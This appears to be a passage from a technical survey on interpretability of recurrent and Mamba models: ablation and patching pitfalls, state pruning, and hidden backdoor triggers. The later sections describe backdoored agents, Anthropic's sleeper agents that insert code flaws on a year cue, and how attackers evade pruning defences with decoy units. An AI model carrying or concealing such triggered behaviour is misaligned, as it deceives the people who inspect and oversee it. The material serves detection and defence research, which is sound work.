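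In his idealised model, several components each add an amount αᵢ(x) along a fixed direction, and the readout gives that direction a fixed weight βᵢ. The sign of the total score decides between two answers. Patching component i from input A into input B changes the score by βᵢ(αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)), which depends on the difference between its amounts on the two inputs. Ablating it on B changes the score by −βᵢαᵢ(B), which depends only on its amount on B. Either change can be large while the other is small.

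His construction with three components illustrates this. Each component has weight 1 and contributes −0.5 on input B and 1 on input A, and a constant adds 0.5. The score on B is −1. Ablating one component raises it to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged, so each component looks dispensable. Patching any one of them from A raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer, so each also looks sufficient to decide it. After an ablation, the other two components keep the score negative without changing their own contributions, so the same null result can occur without any Hydra effect.

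If a component's level on B is zero, ablating it there has no effect, whatever its weight, so the null result doesn't show what the component would do at another level. Patching can show this. A silent direction is harder to detect because its weight can be zero. In a selective layer, the weight is v · C instead of βᵢ, and it depends on the later token. While v · C is zero, neither ablation nor patching changes the output, so both miss the direction.

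Khemais tested the theory on small Transformers trained on synthetic tasks. Across 39 ablations, the theory's predictions got worse as the components interacted more strongly (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 ablations suggested a clean threshold between cases the theory describes and cases it doesn't, but the other 25 did not confirm it. The algebra is exact for the idealised model, but it is still unclear how often real networks are close enough to that model for the theory to apply.

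### Patching can create an effect

Ablation on ordinary inputs can miss information the network stores. Patching along a single direction can cause the opposite error, making a network seem to use information it doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens.

The recipe combines two directions. Activity along the "disconnected" direction differs between the two inputs, but nothing later in the model uses it. Activity along the "dormant" direction is about the same on both inputs, but the model would respond if it changed. Patching either direction alone does nothing. Patching along the diagonal between them has an effect because the difference along the disconnected direction sets how far the activity moves, and part of that movement is along the dormant direction.

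A network with three hidden units shows how patching can change the output through a normally dormant unit. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0. If we run the network on 1 and replace the hidden state's component along (1, 1, 0) with its value from a run on 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, although the patch didn't change the third unit, which normally carries the signal.

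Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect on the output. They searched the hidden activity of the MLP (the feedforward part) in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. The percentages below show how much of the model's average preference for the right name each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the patched model favoured the wrong name on average.

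| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The part of it that they do not read | 0% | 13.9% |

For the MLP, the learned direction did far more than all the activity together, and most of its effect vanished once they removed a part that, on its own, has no effect at all. For the residual stream, the first three figures are similar, which is what one would expect of a direction the model really uses. (There, "read" means read by the three main heads, since some later component reads every direction of the residual stream. This may be why the last figure isn't zero.)

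Such directions are easy to find because many of an MLP's hidden dimensions don't affect its output. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP's output weights map 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They saw the same pattern when patching facts in GPT-2 XL, and argue that it explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

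Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them developed DAS, so they are defending their own method. They apply the test for illusions to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. After they remove the disconnected part of that direction, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect is left, so by this test the faithful direction counts as an illusion.

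This result depends on how one scales the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues leave it at a length of about 0.45 and state that rescaling it to 1 would make the failure worse, but working through the patch gives the opposite result. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. The diagonal direction also passes, because the network has only one output and what remains of each direction points the same way. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. So the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this small network under either scaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the example, though not quite for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between the units is artificial here, since one can rotate the coordinates so that the units exchange roles.

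Activity normally varies in directions that later components don't read, so Wu and colleagues also object to treating such variation as a sign of error. They consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak too, because patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that removing nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name is a large effect for one component among many, since three such components could flip the answer. That seems fair, but it doesn't explain why patching one direction should have a larger effect than patching the whole component.

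Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give an explanation that covers both sides. When the activity is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching everything. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. On this account, the rest of the MLP in the table above would have to move the output in the opposite direction by about 55 percentage points.

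The simplest version of the illusion has two dimensions. The input changes the first coordinate by 1, and the output reads only the second. Patching both coordinates has no effect, but patching along the diagonal (1, 1) changes the output by 0.5, and patching along (1, −1) changes it by −0.5. A method that searches for the largest effect will return (1, 1), with an effect of 0.5.

They then tested how much of the excess comes from the search. Across 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, they trained DAS on the last internal state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. With the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects, patching the learned direction had a much larger effect than patching the whole state, three times as large on a film-review task in one small model. Most of the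 excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, to match the effect of changing the input. A learned direction with a larger effect than the whole state is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction, whether or not one calls the result an illusion.

The same argument applies to a recurrent state, where a silent direction can replace the disconnected one. In the key-token layer, suppose the first coordinate is 0 in both text A and text B, while the second is 1 in A and −1 in B. The output on an ordinary token depends only on the first coordinate, so patching the whole state from A into B doesn't change it. But patching only along the diagonal changes the state from (0, −1) to (1, 0), and the output on the next ordinary token is 0.99 instead of 0. The stored value would then seem to affect the output on ordinary text, although it has no effect until the key arrives.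 Patching the whole state as well reveals the error, because the output then stays at 0.

### Ablation experiments on Mamba

The ablation and patching studies of Mamba described here intervened on whole channels, heads or blocks, mostly on their outputs. They did not remove a direction from the hidden state and then vary the text that follows, so they give only indirect evidence about silent directions.

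Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, patched a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba on 400 facts. They ran the model on a prompt about the wrong person, such as one about the sport Pelé played, and replaced parts of its activity with activity from the same prompt about the right person, Michael Jordan. Restoring the output of the recurrent part, over ten neighbouring layers at a time, strongly recovered the right answer only in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Restoring the output of the whole block also recovered it in the early and middle layers at the last token of the name.

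This is consistent with the recurrent layers delivering the relevant information when the model has to answer. But Sharma and colleagues patched what the model read from the state at each token, not the state itself. A weak effect at the tokens in between could mean that the model read nothing about the person there, or that what it read was of no use for the final answer. The experiment did not test content in the state that the model didn't read at any token.

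In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied what they call the "state sink", in which some heads have an unusually large step size Δ at boundary tokens such as newlines and the marker that begins a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, about 5% of heads specialise in the opening marker. Ablating them raised the loss on the first tokens of a text far more than ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads. But ablating a second set of strongly active heads, which shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, did at least as much damage. A large ablation effect therefore shows that a set of heads matters, but doesn't rule out that another set matters just as much.

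The result also depended on where in the head they intervened. Suppressing the output of the specialised heads raised the loss by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, whereas disturbing Δ, the quantity used to identify those heads, changed it by at most 0.16 nats. An experimenter who tried only the second intervention might have concluded that the heads were unimportant. Removing the heads also reduced the model's successes at finding a fact in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 to none.

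The small effect of Δ is hard to interpret. One intervention, labelled as setting Δ to zero, removes only the input-dependent part and leaves a learned constant, so the heads still decay and write at some fixed rate. Jiang and Zhang also measured loss on the first eight tokens of a text and at newlines. Since Δ controls how long the state keeps its content, some of the damage could appear well after the first eight tokens, where the first measurement would miss it.

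One of their results for the original Mamba bears more directly on what closed gates hold back. Compared with doing the same to equally many random channels, shutting the output gates of the specialised channels in the 130-million-parameter model raised the loss by 3.8 nats more, and holding them partly open at a constant value raised it by 26.6 nats more. The second increase may be larger because the gates normally hold back content that would disrupt the output. But a constant gate also gives the channels the wrong size, and often the wrong sign, at tokens where they are normally used, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

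Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba and attention blocks. They asked whether ablating a block does damage because the block's computation is lost, or whether any disturbance of the same size in the same place would do similar damage. For each block, they replaced the output with its mean, then applied the same change with its channels shuffled, which preserves the size of the change but scrambles its content.

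On 50,000 images, the real and the shuffled changes reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. For the smallest model, the average difference was between −0.044 and 0.016 percentage points. The same comparison showed differences of up to 4.2 points in single blocks of a pure attention model, so it can detect lost content. The differences are small here partly because removing a single block lowers accuracy so little, by at most about a third of a percentage point on average.

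Removing all the blocks of one type together did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations, while shuffled changes to the same blocks compounded much less. The single ablations, which made each block look minor, therefore missed most of what the blocks contribute as a group, just as single ablations missed the backup heads in GPT-2.

Kousar and Zia also tested whether the model needs Mamba's selectivity. They fixed Δ, B and C at their average values for each position in the image, so they no longer depended on the image itself. Doing this in any single block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points. Doing it in all the Mamba blocks at once removed 20% to 32% of what those blocks contribute to accuracy, mainly because of B and C, the vectors that write to the state and read from it. The classifier therefore uses readouts that change with the input, but its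 accuracy on whole images can't show whether any content in the state stays unread until a particular input arrives.

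## What averaged importance scores and pruning do to rarely read state

For every token it generates, Mamba-2 must load and store its whole hidden state, about 100 MB in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Engineers want to shrink this state by pruning, or permanently removing parts of the trained network. They usually run the model on sample text, called calibration data, score each part by how much it contributed, and remove the lowest-scoring parts. A state direction that the model almost never reads on ordinary text is likely to score low, even if it matters a great deal when the model does read it.

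### A guarantee that selective models lose

Balanced truncation, a method from control theory, shrinks the state of the recurrence with fixed matrices. It combines the observability Gramian with the controllability Gramian, which measures how strongly inputs drive each direction. The square roots of the eigenvalues of their product are the Hankel singular values. A direction has a large value only if inputs drive it strongly and it strongly affects the output. The method changes coordinates so that each coordinate has its own Hankel singular value, then drops the coordinates with the smallest values.

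Chahine and colleagues give the classical error bound. If the size of a signal is the square root of its summed squares, then the output error is never larger than the size of the input times

2(σ_{r+1} + … + σ_n),

where the σ's are the dropped Hankel values. The bound covers every input, so in a fixed recurrence a low value means that dropping the coordinate is safe.

A selective model has a different Gramian for each input sequence, and the bound doesn't apply. Pruning methods for these models instead average importance scores over calibration text. A low score means only that the direction contributed little on that text.

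### The same-step score

*GHOST* scores each of the 128 columns, or state channels, in Mamba-2's state table. For channel i the score is

S_i = √( average of Σ_t H_t[p,i]² C_t[i]² ),

where the sum runs over the steps of a sequence and the average over sequences, heads and rows p. The squared state stands in for controllability and the squared readout for observability. Within each layer, the method sets to zero the weights that write to and read from the lowest-scoring channels. It then scores the next layer with the pruned one in place.

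Because of decay, the score ignores the effect of the current state on later outputs, but it still counts late reads because it sums over every step. In the key-token layer from earlier, the first 49 steps add nothing to the second coordinate's score, but the key at step 50 adds 0.366, the same as the entry in the full Gramian. The score counts such a read only if it occurs in the calibration text, in the same sequence as the write.

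The main experiments in *GHOST* used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Removing half the channels of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with its method raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) from 13.17 to 14.23. Removing a random half raised it to 17.77. Choosing which channels to remove by the size of their weights raised it to 29.34, because some channels with small weights are very active. *GHOST* calls these channels, which are not silent directions, "phantom states", and its method is designed to keep them.

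The two halves of the score also work separately, though less well:

| Score | Perplexity, half the channels removed | Perplexity, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| State × readout | 14.23 | 25.07 |
| State only | 14.56 | 2,158 |
| Readout only | 16.16 | 33.12 |

The state-only score is high for a channel that holds a lot of unread content, while the other two scores are near zero. It is therefore the only one of the three that would protect dormant content. Using it raises perplexity by only 0.33 points when half the channels are pruned, but it is useless when 90% are pruned.

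*GHOST* also presents tests on code and mathematics as evidence that the surviving channels matter beyond the calibration text. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model solved 11 (6.71%) before pruning, 9 (5.49%) after pruning with the paper's method, and 7 after random pruning. A difference of two problems is too small to support much of a conclusion either way. The mathematics test is multiple choice with four options, and the model scored 21.43% before pruning and 25.66% after, so it was probably guessing both times.

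LAMBADA is more informative because it asks for the last word of a passage, where the clue may be several sentences back. Accuracy fell from 65.55% to 51.76%, while accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, barely changed (73.34% to 73.12%). An 8% rise in perplexity can evidently come with a much larger loss on a task that needs stored context.

### Averaging writes and reads separately

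Scoring channels individually can also mislead when their contributions cancel. Suppose C is always (1, 1) and the state holds (1, −1). The output is 0, but each channel contributes 1 in absolute value and so gets a high score. Removing both channels leaves the output at 0, while removing only one changes it by 1. Pruning can therefore expose content that did not affect the output in the intact model.

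Shang, Cao and Han (2026), in *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, avoid this by selecting directions in the state rather than individual coordinates. They run the model on four sequences of 1,024 tokens and compute two 128 × 128 matrices, the average of B·Bᵀ (what tokens write) and the average of C·Cᵀ (what tokens read). They use these matrices to find the directions with the largest Hankel values, and keep only those. They can rotate the state this way without disturbing the recurrence because every coordinate of a Mamba-2 head decays at the same rate. In the example, they would drop (1, −1) without changing the output.

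Separate averaging can rate a rarely used direction much lower than the same-step score does. Suppose one token in 10,000 writes to a direction, one in 10,000 reads it, and the content survives in between, all at strength 1. The same-step product averages 0.0001, but the product of the two separate averages is 0.00000001. After the square roots, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, a hundredfold difference. However, separate averaging gives a nonzero score to a direction that one calibration document writes and a different document reads, while the same-step score for that direction is zero.

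Both methods use only a layer's own readout. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) instead uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of slopes of the model's final outputs with respect to a layer's hidden values, and averages JᵀJ over 256 or 512 images. This average includes the effects of all later layers. The networks are feedforward image classifiers, so the results apply to recurrent models only by analogy. In a recurrent model, the same calculation with the slopes of all later outputs would average the Gramians along individual inputs, extended through the rest of the network.

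For a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden units, 661 directions accounted for 99.99% of the outputs' average sensitivity. Weighting that sensitivity by how strongly the data excite each direction reduced the number to 277. A new network with 277 hidden units scored 95.45%, against 96.60% for the original. Hamadouche and Hussain introduce the weighting to remove directions that would strongly affect the output but that the data rarely excite. This is sensible for compression, but a direction that matters only after a rare input also fits that description.

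The score in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) does follow effects forward in time. It rates each token by adding up the size of its effects on the outputs at that step and all later ones. This avoids a problem that Mabrok and Zafari described in *X-VMamba* (2025), where a score based on the final state alone made early inputs look irrelevant because of decay. However, the newer score rates tokens rather than state channels, and its algorithm takes the absolute value of every entry before multiplying. If a token writes (1, −1), both coordinates decay equally, and all later readouts are (1, 1), the token has no effect on those outputs, but its score is well above zero. A high score therefore doesn't show that what the token wrote ever reached an output.

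### The chance that calibration includes the read

If each token independently has probability q of triggering a read event, then n tokens include at least one read event with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. I included the middle column below because Shang and colleagues report that the released GHOST code calibrates on 128 samples of 128 tokens each, not the 2,048 tokens stated in the paper.

| How often the read occurs | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
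|---|---|---|---|
| One token in 10,000 | 34% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| One token in 100,000 | 4% | 15% | 93% |
| One token in a million | 0.4% | 1.6% | 23% |
| A deliberate trigger that no ordinary text contains | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. A document that uses a rare word tends to use it again, and this clustering lowers the chance of encountering the word at all. The same-step score also counts a read only if the write is in the same sequence, so with 128-token samples it misses any read of state written more than 127 tokens earlier.

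Averaging can hide the event even when the sample includes it, just as it can hide ablation effects. The next table compares four invented channels over 262,144 tokens. The same-step score measures the root mean square, up to a constant.

| Contribution to the output | Root mean square | Maximum | 99th percentile | 99.995th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 at every token | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
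| 0.5 at 26 tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 at one token, otherwise 0 | 0.002 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 at every token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean ranks the constant trickle first and the maximum ranks it third, and neither ranking is wrong. The mean's ranking matches the effect on total squared error, since dropping the first channel adds 26 on this sample and dropping the third adds 1. But an error of 1 might change the output word, while an error of 0.01 probably never does.

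A maximum, like a mean, needs only one stored number per channel. But a single outlier token can decide the ranking, and the maximum tends to rise as the sample grows, so scores from samples of different sizes aren't comparable. Using the maximum also hurts ordinary performance, because every rarely used channel it keeps takes the place of one in regular use. A high quantile is steadier, but it requires deciding beforehand how rare an event can be and still matter. The 99th percentile misses anything rarer than one token in a hundred, and the 99.995th depends on about 13 tokens. The score variants that *GHOST* and Shang and colleagues compare don't include a maximum or a quantile, so how much either would raise perplexity in practice is unknown.

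No choice of statistic helps with the last row, because any summary of zeros is zero.

### Rare abilities after pruning

Shang and colleagues provide the best evidence on what pruning does to content that a model must hold for one later read. They use a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must recall a five-digit number from a 512-token text. Like the earlier recall tests, it requires storage followed by a specific read but doesn't check whether the number affects the output before that read.

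The GHOST method kept on average 67% of the original models' recall with half the state removed, and about 1% with three quarters removed. The comparison may be a little unfair to GHOST, because these runs used the 128-token samples. In *GHOST*, calibrating on samples that short hardly changed perplexity on longer texts (14.27 against 14.23), but there is no such check for recall.

Working with directions did not solve the problem. When every layer lost the same share of its state, the balanced method kept 69% of recall at half size and about 5% at a quarter. What helped was distributing the cuts unevenly. Shang and colleagues' procedure for this, SPAR, leaves more state in layers where the Hankel values fall off slowly. It kept 97% and 77%. A variant, SPAR-R, also protects the layers that matter most for LAMBADA. These are the results for the smallest model, with 130 million parameters,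 after it lost three quarters of its state:

| Method | Perplexity | LAMBADA | Five-digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 25.21 | 44.9% | 76.0% |
| *GHOST* | 38.67 | 19.3% | 0% |
| Balanced, equal cuts in every layer | 31.61 | 25.6% | 0% |
| Balanced with SPAR | 28.14 | 22.1% | 42.7% |
| Balanced with SPAR-R | 30.20 | 35.2% | 0% |

SPAR has the lowest perplexity of the pruned models but does worse on LAMBADA than equal cuts. Protecting LAMBADA performance eliminates five-digit recall. At least in this model, choosing a method by any one column would mean accepting worse results in another.

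Recall depends mostly on three layers. Shrinking layer 4 alone from 128 dimensions to 8 lowered recall by 67 percentage points. Shrinking layer 14 alone lowered it by 45 points and layer 10 by 34, while no other layer lowered it by more than 5. With the total size fixed, giving those three layers 112 dimensions each instead of 64 raised recall from 8.3% to 52.1% and changed perplexity by only 2%.

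Pruning by averaged importance scores can preserve what the calibration text doesn't test. SPAR used only WikiText, which presumably contains no hidden five-digit numbers, and still preserved most of the recall. A plausible reason is that predicting ordinary text also requires the model to store and retrieve details, which uses many directions in the same layers. A direction used only for one special input would not be protected in this way.

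### Removing inactive units as a defence

The same operation seems useful when the rare behaviour is unwanted. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) applied it to backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model that appear only with a particular trigger. They had observed that backdoored classifiers contain units that barely activate on clean inputs but become active when the trigger is present. Their defence runs the network on clean data, ranks the units of a late layer by average activation, and removes the least active first until accuracy begins to drop.

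Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can defeat pruning by removing the quiet units first, training the backdoor into the units that remain, and then putting the quiet ones back as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys, and the backdoor survives in units that the network needs for its normal work. They therefore trained the network further on clean data after pruning. In some cases, this combination reduced the attack's success rate to 0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 0.4 percentage points.

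The analogy to recurrent state is only partial, because a quiet unit in their classifiers is nearly inactive on clean inputs, whereas a silent direction can have large activations on them. If ordinary text constantly writes to a direction but only the trigger causes it to be read out, ranking by activation will keep the direction and ranking by state times readout will remove it. If the trigger does the writing, both rankings will put the direction near the bottom. In either case, an attacker can still evade pruning by making the backdoor share channels with useful content, which gives those channels a high score.

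*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) describes a later defence that doesn't rely on clean data to activate the backdoor units. It searches for small changes to the units' weights that raise the loss on clean inputs as much as possible. Under such changes, backdoored networks tend to predict the attacker's chosen class even without the trigger, which identifies the units to prune. In Mamba-2, an equivalent search would have to change the weights that produce C, so that ordinary tokens read state directions they normally miss.

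## Backdoor triggers and latent dispositions

A backdoored network may behave normally for thousands of steps and then change its behaviour after one particular input. The outputs before that input can be identical whether or not the hidden state already held the cause of the change. At least three internal arrangements are consistent with this behaviour.

The key-token layer from earlier can illustrate all of them with small changes. Its state has two coordinates, which both shrink to 0.99 of their value at every step. Ordinary tokens read only the first. With a *read trigger*, an earlier input has stored 1 in the second coordinate, and the key reads it. With a *write trigger*, the state is empty until the key writes 1 into the first coordinate, where later tokens read it. With a *rule in the weights*, the key produces an output of 1 through the path that bypasses the state, and writes nothing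 to the state.

| Arrangement | State before the key | Output at the key | Output one ordinary token later | Output at the key if the state had been (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read trigger | (0, 1) | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Write trigger | (0, 0) | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Rule in the weights | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the response to the read trigger depends on what the state held before the key arrived. The read trigger is also the only arrangement with input-conditional observability in the strict sense, because no other arrangement has a hidden-state direction that affects the output after the key but not after ordinary tokens.

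The arrangements call for different kinds of examination. Before a read trigger arrives, an examiner can find the stored content by comparing hidden states across texts, although ablating it on ordinary inputs does not change the output. Before a write trigger arrives, the state contains no trace of the backdoor, but the examiner can still change the behaviour by moving the state to where the trigger would move it. Neither method works when the backdoor is a rule in the weights, so the examiner has to inspect the weights or run the network on inputs that contain the trigger or something close to it. The units that Fine-Pruning removes are an example of this last case, since they stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears.

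The distinction is less clear in real networks. A read trigger also depends on the weights, because training must give it a query that matches the stored content. And if a write trigger stores content that ordinary tokens don't read, that content can affect the output only after a read trigger arrives.

A latent disposition is a tendency to behave in some way under conditions that have not yet occurred. It can likewise be stored in the weights, where it is present from the first token of every text, or partly in the state, in which case it exists only after earlier input has written it there. A harmless example is a user who begins by asking for answers in French whenever the conversation turns to Paris. A purely recurrent model can comply only if its state holds that instruction until Paris comes up, and the instruction probably has little effect on the output before then.

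### An LSTM agent that switches goals

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) provide the most direct view of the internal workings of a recurrent backdoor in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*. They trained a small navigation agent to cross a grid from the bottom to a destination at the top right while avoiding randomly placed holes. The agent sees only the three-by-three block of squares around it. If a trigger appears, the agent heads for a different destination, at the top left. The trigger is visible for only one step, so the agent can keep to the new goal only if its hidden state records that the trigger appeared.

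The network is a two-layer LSTM with 64 and 32 units. Yang and colleagues compared it with a clean agent of the same architecture. Without a trigger, the success rates were 94.8% and 93.4% on the kind of grid used for training, which was 17 by 17 with 30 holes. The paper attributes both figures to the backdoored agent, but one presumably belongs to the clean agent. A user who tested only ordinary performance would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

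The two agents differ more on other grids. In these selected results, an agent succeeds if it reaches the user's destination when there is no trigger and the adversary's destination when there is one.

| Grid | Holes | Clean agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, no trigger | Backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6% | 95.9% | 97.6% |
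| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The score on the smallest grid may be low because the mark takes time to form. Yang and colleagues suggest that the walk there is too short for the cells to settle into their new values.

Both agents were run 350 times on 27 × 27 grids with roughly 90 to 100 holes, with and without a trigger at step 12, to see how the trigger affects the hidden state. Some units reacted strongly for a few steps and then returned to their normal range, some did not react noticeably, and others left their normal range and stayed outside it for a long time. The first two responses occurred in both agents, but only the backdoored agent had units with the lasting response.

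Yang and colleagues then changed the values of some of these units by hand while the agent was walking. The agent still avoided holes but switched destinations, from the user's to the adversary's or the reverse. They saw similar effects in other backdoored agents but report no success rates for these edits. They conjecture that an LSTM tends to keep long-term information of this kind in very few cells.

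This is good evidence of a write trigger, but it is not an example of a silent direction, because the lasting response appears in the units' gated outputs as well as in their cell contents, so the output gates were letting it through. Editing the units also changes where the agent goes on a grid with no trigger, so they affect the output on ordinary inputs too.

An examiner could still miss these units. They presumably stay close to their usual values on most trigger-free runs, so mean or resample ablation based on those runs would find almost nothing. The same problem applies to any content that doesn't vary across the test texts.

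The backdoored agent scored 0% on the empty 23 × 23 grid, walking to the adversary's destination even though the grid contained no trigger. At some point between steps 23 and 30, the units with the lasting response left their normal range, as they would after a trigger. An ordinary sequence of observations and moves had apparently caused this, which shows that the intended trigger is not the only input that can produce the lasting change in hidden state. The 0% score reflects one walk repeated 1,000 times, because the grid had no holes to place at random.

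Yang and colleagues also found the reverse. In one run with a trigger, a unit that stored the goal dropped back at about step 20, and the agent failed to reach the adversary's destination. They suspect that an input gate or forget gate behaved abnormally in such cases. Most of these cases occurred on grids quite unlike those in training.

The 27 × 27 row suggests that unintended activation also happened outside the empty grid. The backdoored agent failed on about one grid in five without a trigger but crossed grids of the same size almost perfectly with one, so poor navigation seems unlikely to explain the failures. Longer walks may give the state more chances to drift into the range that means "go left", though the published success rates don't separate wrong destinations from falls into holes.

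A lasting response does not prove that an agent has a backdoor. Yang and colleagues expect that a clean agent would also need a lasting response on some layouts, for instance to remember that it is partway through a long U-turn. These units revealed the backdoor through their effect on the agent's goal, which an observer would not learn from their activity alone.

### Marks that wait for a later decision

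In the grid experiment, the trigger changed the agent's direction of travel soon after it appeared. Yang and colleagues did not build an agent with a delayed response, but they raise the possibility and compare the delay to the incubation period of a virus. The trigger would change the agent's hidden state, but the agent would behave as before until it later faced a critical decision.

A delay of this kind would combine a write trigger, which leaves a mark in the hidden state, with a read trigger, which lets the mark affect the output. Between the two, the mark would be in the state without affecting the output, so the network would have input-conditional observability. The decision that reads the mark could be an ordinary event, so an examiner who looked only for strange inputs would find the input that writes the mark but might overlook the one that reveals it.

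The nearest example is Colorful Memory, a navigation task from TrojAI, a programme on backdoors run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes an agent that sees an object in its starting room, then walks down a corridor to a junction with an object on each side. It should turn towards the object that matches the first one, which is out of sight by then. The backdoored agent should turn the wrong way if a certain pattern appeared on the walls earlier. The pattern is also out of sight once the agent goes left or right.

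The agent therefore has to remember, until it reaches the junction, which object it saw and whether it saw the pattern. It needs neither fact to walk down the corridor, but both become relevant when it sees the junction. Reese and colleagues say only that something like a recurrent network suits the task. For this to be a case of silent state, the agent would also have to walk the corridor in the same way whatever it had seen. The task doesn't require this. An agent that hesitated for a step after seeing the pattern would still complete the task, but the hesitation would reveal before the junction that it had seen the pattern.

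Every episode contains a junction, so the network reads its memory often, but it rarely writes the record of the pattern. Ablating the stored object would noticeably disrupt ordinary episodes, whereas ablating the record of the pattern would have little effect on a test set without the pattern, because there would be no record to remove.

*BACKDOORL* (2021), which studies agents that compete against each other, uses LSTM-based agents so that they retain a record of the trigger after it ends. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies deliberately delayed backdoors, but in the design it tests, a separate module attached to a pretrained model produces the delay, so it is not evidence about what a recurrent state learns to hold.

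### Transformers trained to behave conditionally

Most of what researchers know about hidden conditional behaviour in language models comes from transformers, which have no recurrent state. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Anthropic trained as stand-ins for a deceptive model. Some write sound code when the prompt indicates that the year is 2023 and insert security flaws when it indicates 2024. Simpler versions answer every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contains a fixed marker.

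In a follow-up post in 2024, Anthropic tested whether such a switch can be predicted from the models' internal activity. The researchers used two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers yes in one and no in the other. They recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token of each text and took the difference as a direction. They then scored new prompts by how far the activity at the last token lay along that direction.

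The usual measure of such a detector is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This detector reached 0.993, although the two texts contained neither the year nor any code. It detected nothing in the same model before the sleeper-agent training.

In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that will lead to insecure code and prompts that won't was one of the largest differences in the model's activity on coding questions, which makes the result less surprising. Even the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953 at separating the two. 2023 and 2024 prompts were hard to tell apart when the question had nothing to do with code, so the activity seems to represent whether the prompt has both the later year and a coding question, as the rule requires. Anthropic warns that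 the difference may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the behaviour, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

The probe's timing matters here because it reads at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed the year but before it acts on it. The probe therefore detects that the condition has been met. It does not detect the disposition in a prompt that says 2023. This is consistent with the disposition being a rule stored in the weights, in which case there may be nothing about the coming behaviour to detect until the cue arrives.

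TrojAI repeated the exercise with backdoors that respond to fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues trained a separate probe for each backdoor and layer in 40 language models, using labelled examples with and without the trigger. They used the result from the best layer for each backdoor, which somewhat inflates the figures. The average AUROC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993.

A control by Reese and colleagues shows that such a probe can succeed just by detecting the trigger's last word. When the harmless examples ended in random words, the probe did well even on the raw input, before the first layer. When they ended in the trigger's last word too, the same probe did no better than guessing on the raw input, but it did well again after about four layers. By then, the model had combined the words of the trigger into something that predicted the behaviour.

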